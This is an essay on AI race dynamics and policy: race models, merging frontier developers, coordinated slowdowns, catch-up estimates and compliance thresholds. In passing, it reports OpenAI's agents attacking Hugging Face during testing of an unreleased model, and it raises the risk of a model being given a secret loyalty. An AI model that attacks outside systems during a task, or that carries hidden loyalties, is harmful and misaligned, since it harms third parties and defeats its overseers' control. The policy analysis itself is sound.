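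Limits on computing power also hold back the leader, but that doesn't necessarily help followers. If running experiments becomes the main constraint, a developer's pace will depend more on how many chips it has and less on how good its models are. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had more computing power than Anthropic at the end of 2025, which would help them stay close. Most other developers had far less and would find it harder to catch up.

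A leader can also choose to slow down. thezvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying the company has at times given up "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. If a leader moving at twice today's pace stopped its research for two months, it would lose four months of progress at today's pace, and its lead after a year would be 12 months instead of 16. Delaying a model's release while still using it internally would not slow the leader's research, and would keep the model's outputs from followers for longer.

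## Should policy aim for fewer frontier developers or more?

Having fewer frontier developers would leave each with fewer rivals to race against and make it easier for them to agree to slow down, but having more would make it harder for one company or government to control the technology. Existing proposals range from merging the leading Western developers into one project to paying for newcomers' computing power. Governments can also regulate how developers behave without trying to change how many there are, although such rules often affect who can afford to enter.

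### The case for fewer: a model of a race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a mathematical model in which $n$ teams compete to create the first very powerful AI. It works like this:

1. Each team has a capability $c$, a random number between 0 and $\mu$. It chooses a level of safety $s$ between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
2. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is $c - s$. The team with the highest score wins, and the race ends.
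3. The winner's AI works with probability $s$ and causes a disaster with probability $1 - s$.
4. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at $1 - e$. The number $e$ measures enmity. At 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

A team can gain at most one point by neglecting safety, so capability mostly decides the race when $\mu$ is large, but a careless team can beat a much more capable one when $\mu$ is small.

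Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, the point at which no team can do better by changing only its own level of safety. In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount $\varepsilon$ raises its chance of winning by about $\varepsilon/\mu$. Winning in a rival's place is worth $se$ to it. But the team had a $1/n$ chance of winning anyway, and in that case it has made a disaster more likely by $\varepsilon$. The gain and the loss balance when

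$$\frac{se}{\mu} = \frac{1}{n}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad s = \frac{\mu}{en}$$

If this comes to more than 1, every team chooses complete safety.

In this case, enmity and the number of teams affect the risk only through their product, so halving the enmity between ten teams reduces the risk exactly as much as merging them into five. Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging mergers, but also building trust, sharing technology and agreeing on common aims.

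The results change when teams know more. The table applies the model's formulas to teams with an enmity of 0.5, and gives the probability of disaster:

| What each team knows | 2 teams, $\mu = 1$ | 5 teams, $\mu = 1$ | 2 teams, $\mu = 4$ | 5 teams, $\mu = 4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Its own capability | 56% | 72% | 4.7% | 4.0% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 12% | 27% |

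Extra teams usually make a disaster more likely. When everyone's capability is public, the winner takes more risks the closer the second team is, and a close second is more likely when there are more teams. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal, because then only weak teams neglect safety, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

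The last row probably fits AI development best, because developers publish benchmark scores and can test each other's products. Developers also have unreleased models, which make AI development a little more like the row above.

### What the model leaves out

The percentages aren't forecasts, since nobody knows the real values of $\mu$ and $e$. The model also assumes a single race with a single winner, which doesn't look much like AI development so far. The best AI model has typically led for about seven weeks, so a developer that neglects safety may gain a few weeks of extra sales rather than a permanent victory. The assumption would fit better if automated research let one developer pull far ahead.

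In the model, only the winner can cause a disaster. But in July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing an unreleased model, so a developer can evidently do harm without winning. Leaving out harm by the other developers makes the case for fewer developers look weaker than it is. If each developer independently had a 5% chance of causing a serious accident in a given year, the chance of at least one accident would be 14% with three developers and 37% with nine.

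Other omissions from the model point the opposite way. A commenter in the online discussion *ai arms race* suggested that teams may need some safety to build AI that works in the real world. A bank won't pay for an agent that ignores its instructions, so precautions can win customers as well as take time. The commenter also proposed adding a government regulator to the model.

### The case for several developers

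Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines the effects of merging all Western work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most intellectual work, into one project. It concludes that merging would probably do more harm than good, mainly by concentrating power, but stresses that this conclusion is very uncertain.

A single project would face no Western competitor with the expertise and the motive to expose abuses. Its staff could more easily give a model a secret loyalty to one person or group. With no rival forcing it to sell its best models, the project could also keep them for itself and leave everyone else with worse AI. In September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, named excessive concentration of power and loss of control as the two main risks from AI, according to *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026).

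Careful design could limit these dangers. For example, the project could let many companies adapt its model and compete to sell it. It could also accept limits on lobbying and on its ties to government. Forethought objects that a powerful project could later drop such rules, whereas a company can't get rid of real competitors just by deciding to.

Merging would remove most racing within the West, but perhaps less than the Armstrong model suggests. Teams inside one project can still race each other, and regulation could calm a race between several projects. Competition can also improve safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive writes that when recruits say they chose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he says, those companies usually take more interest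 in the practice. The blogger thezvi replies that Anthropic is also racing to build superintelligence, which pushes others to do the same, and that candidates may praise a practice mainly to get the job.

China might respond to a Western merger by merging its own developers. If the purpose of the merger were to beat China, pausing the project at a dangerous moment might be politically harder.

Forethought is unsure about security too. A single project would have fewer systems to defend and could get the government's best protection, but it would also attract more determined spies. Several developers could be secure enough if the government set high standards, though they had a long way to go in 2024. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, judged that no company met the third of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND. That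 level would probably stop criminal gangs but not states.

Having several developers also protects users and researchers against a single failure. If every hospital used one project's model, one serious flaw could affect them all. A single project that chose the wrong research approach would have no rival to show that another worked better. This protection is weaker if developers train on each other's outputs, because their models may then share flaws.

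### Proposals that would change the number

Belfield proposes a partnership between the United States, its allies and private companies to carry out frontier training runs. The partners would start with a pilot project, invest more if it worked, and then bring in the remaining projects. They would seek agreements with adversaries only after that. The main incentive to join would be access to advanced chips, which countries without certified regulation couldn't import.

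Such a merger would strengthen the combined project, but not overwhelmingly. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXAI together used about 3.5 times as much computing power as OpenAI alone at the end of 2025. This equals five to six months of progress under the earlier formula for catch-up lags, with efficiency tripling each year. Bureaucracy could reduce that gain.

The merger also wouldn't end the international race. Nine developers were within a year of the leader in June 2026, and merging the five American ones would leave five developers, four of them Chinese. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* includes a draft treaty for a project run by several governments, but its author doesn't plan to take the research further.

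Belfield assumes that progress will keep depending on ever larger training runs, and says the plan would be much less compelling if better algorithms or distributed training reduced that dependence. A merged project could control the frontier, but without strict limits on chips, it couldn't stop others from reaching the same capability later at lower cost.

Competition authorities could preserve the number of developers by blocking mergers. They could also require cloud companies to rent chips to all developers on fair terms, or to separate their cloud and model businesses. Breaking up a leading developer would increase the number directly, but it would divide its chips. If OpenAI had split into two equal companies at the end of 2025, each would have had less computing power than Meta's AI laboratory.

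Public computing power would help followers much more than frontier developers. If a model like DeepSeek-V4-Pro costs roughly $210 million in chip rental, including experiments, a public programme with $1 billion could pay for the computing power of four or five developers of such models. The same money would cover just over three weeks' rent on as many chips as Anthropic had in December 2025.

Protecting open-weight models would also mainly help followers. Governments could exempt these models from some rules or fund their development, so that newcomers always had a recent base model to adapt. But safety advocates worry that users can remove the safeguards from a model they have downloaded. The developer also can't recall downloaded copies, so a later decision to slow down is less effective.

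### Attempts to slow down together

Developers have found it hard to slow down alone. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which describes intense competitive pressure not to do so. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for a joint slowdown. In August there was something like an informal lull at the frontier. *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) compared it to the yellow flag in a motor race, except that no formal agreement required anyone to slow down.

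On 12 September, Amodei (2026) proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier*: outside evaluators would work inside each company, developers in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, and governments would seek a global agreement. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest developers endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

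The small number of leaders probably helped. Three developers form three pairs that have to trust each other, while nine form 36. If each developer had a 95% chance of keeping a promise, the chance that all would keep it would be 86% with three developers and 63% with nine. Amodei argues that one company abandoning its voluntary commitments is enough to endanger the public, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

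However, agreements between a few large rivals attract scrutiny under competition law. UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展* explains that a joint slowdown could count as a cartel, and that OpenAI asked members of Congress whether it would be legal. A law requiring a slowdown would largely avoid this problem, and would also bind companies that didn't want to cooperate.

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. The signatories include all five American developers that were within a year of the leader in June, but none of the four Chinese ones. Mistral and the neolabs didn't sign either.

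Chinese developers showed little interest in slowing down. They released 16 models in one month while Amodei was calling for restraint, according to NDTV Profit's *16 AI Models In One Month*. An engineer at DeepSeek rejected a slowdown because he didn't trust Anthropic or OpenAI to keep advanced AI open and affordable. The United States and China agreed in September to set up a hotline for AI incidents and hold further talks, but neither measure limits the pace of development. Since nearly all frontier developers are in these two countries, a binding agreement might need only two governments to enforce it.

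Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026) reported that by the start of December the calls for a slowdown had produced no new American laws and no real enforcement. President Trump opposed slowing down because he feared losing the American lead. In his second essay, on 30 November, Amodei asked Congress for mandatory risk assessments, independent testing and evaluators inside companies. He also proposed a 60-to-90-day wait before a much more capable model could help build its successors, and powers to block training or release when safeguards fall behind.

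The same day, OpenAI proposed limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence, but didn't say what role the government should play. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn It’s* (2026), Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to go further with a bill that would permanently outlaw superintelligent AI, so no developer could legally build it.

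Anthropic has put a few of its proposals into practice. It delayed pre-training its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January, although smaller research runs continued. It also plans to try a 14-day wait before using new models in research on their successors, much shorter than the wait it wants the law to require. Evaluators have begun work inside the company, but thezvi says developers have not given evaluators the full promised access, partly to protect trade secrets.

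### How long could the leaders slow down?

Suppose followers are $L$ months behind and normally progress as fast as the leaders. The leaders then slow to a fraction $p$ of their old pace. If a share $d$ of the followers' progress depends on copying the leaders, the followers slow down too, and they catch up after

$$T = \frac{L}{(1-p)(1-d)}$$

months. With a seven-month lead and followers who don't depend on the leaders at all, the leaders could stop completely for seven months or work at half speed for 14. If half of the followers' progress came from copying, these times would double.

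Slowing down more gently makes the lead last longer, but doesn't change how far the leaders can fall behind their original schedule before followers catch up. In this example the limit is seven months, or 14 months if half of the followers' progress depends on copying.

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow American ones. It concludes that the United States could slow down considerably and probably keep its lead. By the catch-up formula, a developer that gives up half its computing power loses only about three months. If American developers held back finished models for an extra six months, Chinese developers would have to wait longer to learn from them, so the real gap might not shrink.

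Whether this is long enough depends on what the time is for. Amodei thinks that even one or two extra years of safety research could greatly reduce the risk. A 14-month delay would fall within that range, but a seven-month delay would not. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years, which no American lead can provide. He recommends pausing AI research as soon as possible and trying hard to negotiate an international agreement.

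A larger lead might not persuade the United States to slow down either. When Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead of China would be far enough, nobody had a clear answer (*Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*).

Slowing down is much less favourable for one company acting alone. OpenAI and Anthropic had nearly equal scores in June 2026, so either could lose its place almost immediately if it slowed down while the other continued.

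### How regulation affects entry

A fixed compute threshold covers more developers every year. In October 2026 David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, criticised Anthropic's draft bill, which treated models above $10^{25}$ FLOP as frontier models. He objected that the bill would eventually cover much smaller start-ups, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

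Sacks has a good point about the threshold. Many start-ups can already afford a training run of that size, yet the threshold would narrowly miss a model as capable as DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Belfield says governments intend to raise compute thresholds, but legislation can easily fall behind as training runs grow.

Revenue thresholds protect small companies more directly. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, applies its strictest duties only to developers that have trained a model with more than $10^{26}$ FLOP and have annual revenue above $500 million. A rule like this exempts Mistral from those duties, since its annual revenue is about $400 million. But it would also exempt Safe Superintelligence, which sells nothing, even if it trained the most capable model in the world.

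Sacks also objects that compliance is a fixed cost, which large developers can absorb but start-ups can't, especially if they make many small custom models. Belfield replies in effect that compliance would cost only a small fraction of developing a frontier model. Both could be right about different developers. If the rules cost every developer $20 million a year, that would be 0.03% of Anthropic's annualised revenue in the third quarter of 2026, but 5% of Mistral's. Stricter state laws on top of a federal minimum, which Amodei wants to allow, could raise the cost for both companies.

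Compliance costs would probably have little effect on the number of frontier developers. Under the free-entry formula, adding 5% to the sunk cost reduces the number of developers the market can support by just over 2%. Adding 50%, which is more plausible for a small developer, reduces it by 18%. Exempting small developers would therefore prevent most of this reduction, but the rules would not cover any dangerous model that one of them built.

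Critics accuse Anthropic of using safety rules to protect its own position. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* says Anthropic's proposals would strangle new companies, and Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to giving so much influence to the head of the company that is winning the race. The economist Alex Tabarrok doubts the accusation, arguing that companies usually capture regulation slowly and out of public view, and lose influence when an issue becomes politically important.

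Amodei's proposal for a compulsory wait before using a new model for research would mainly hold back the leaders, giving others time to catch up. He says his proposed rules should apply only to companies with the most powerful models or ones close to them, but leaves regulators to set the threshold. His measures against distillation and chip sales to China are more likely to protect incumbents, because followers use distillation and those chips to keep up.
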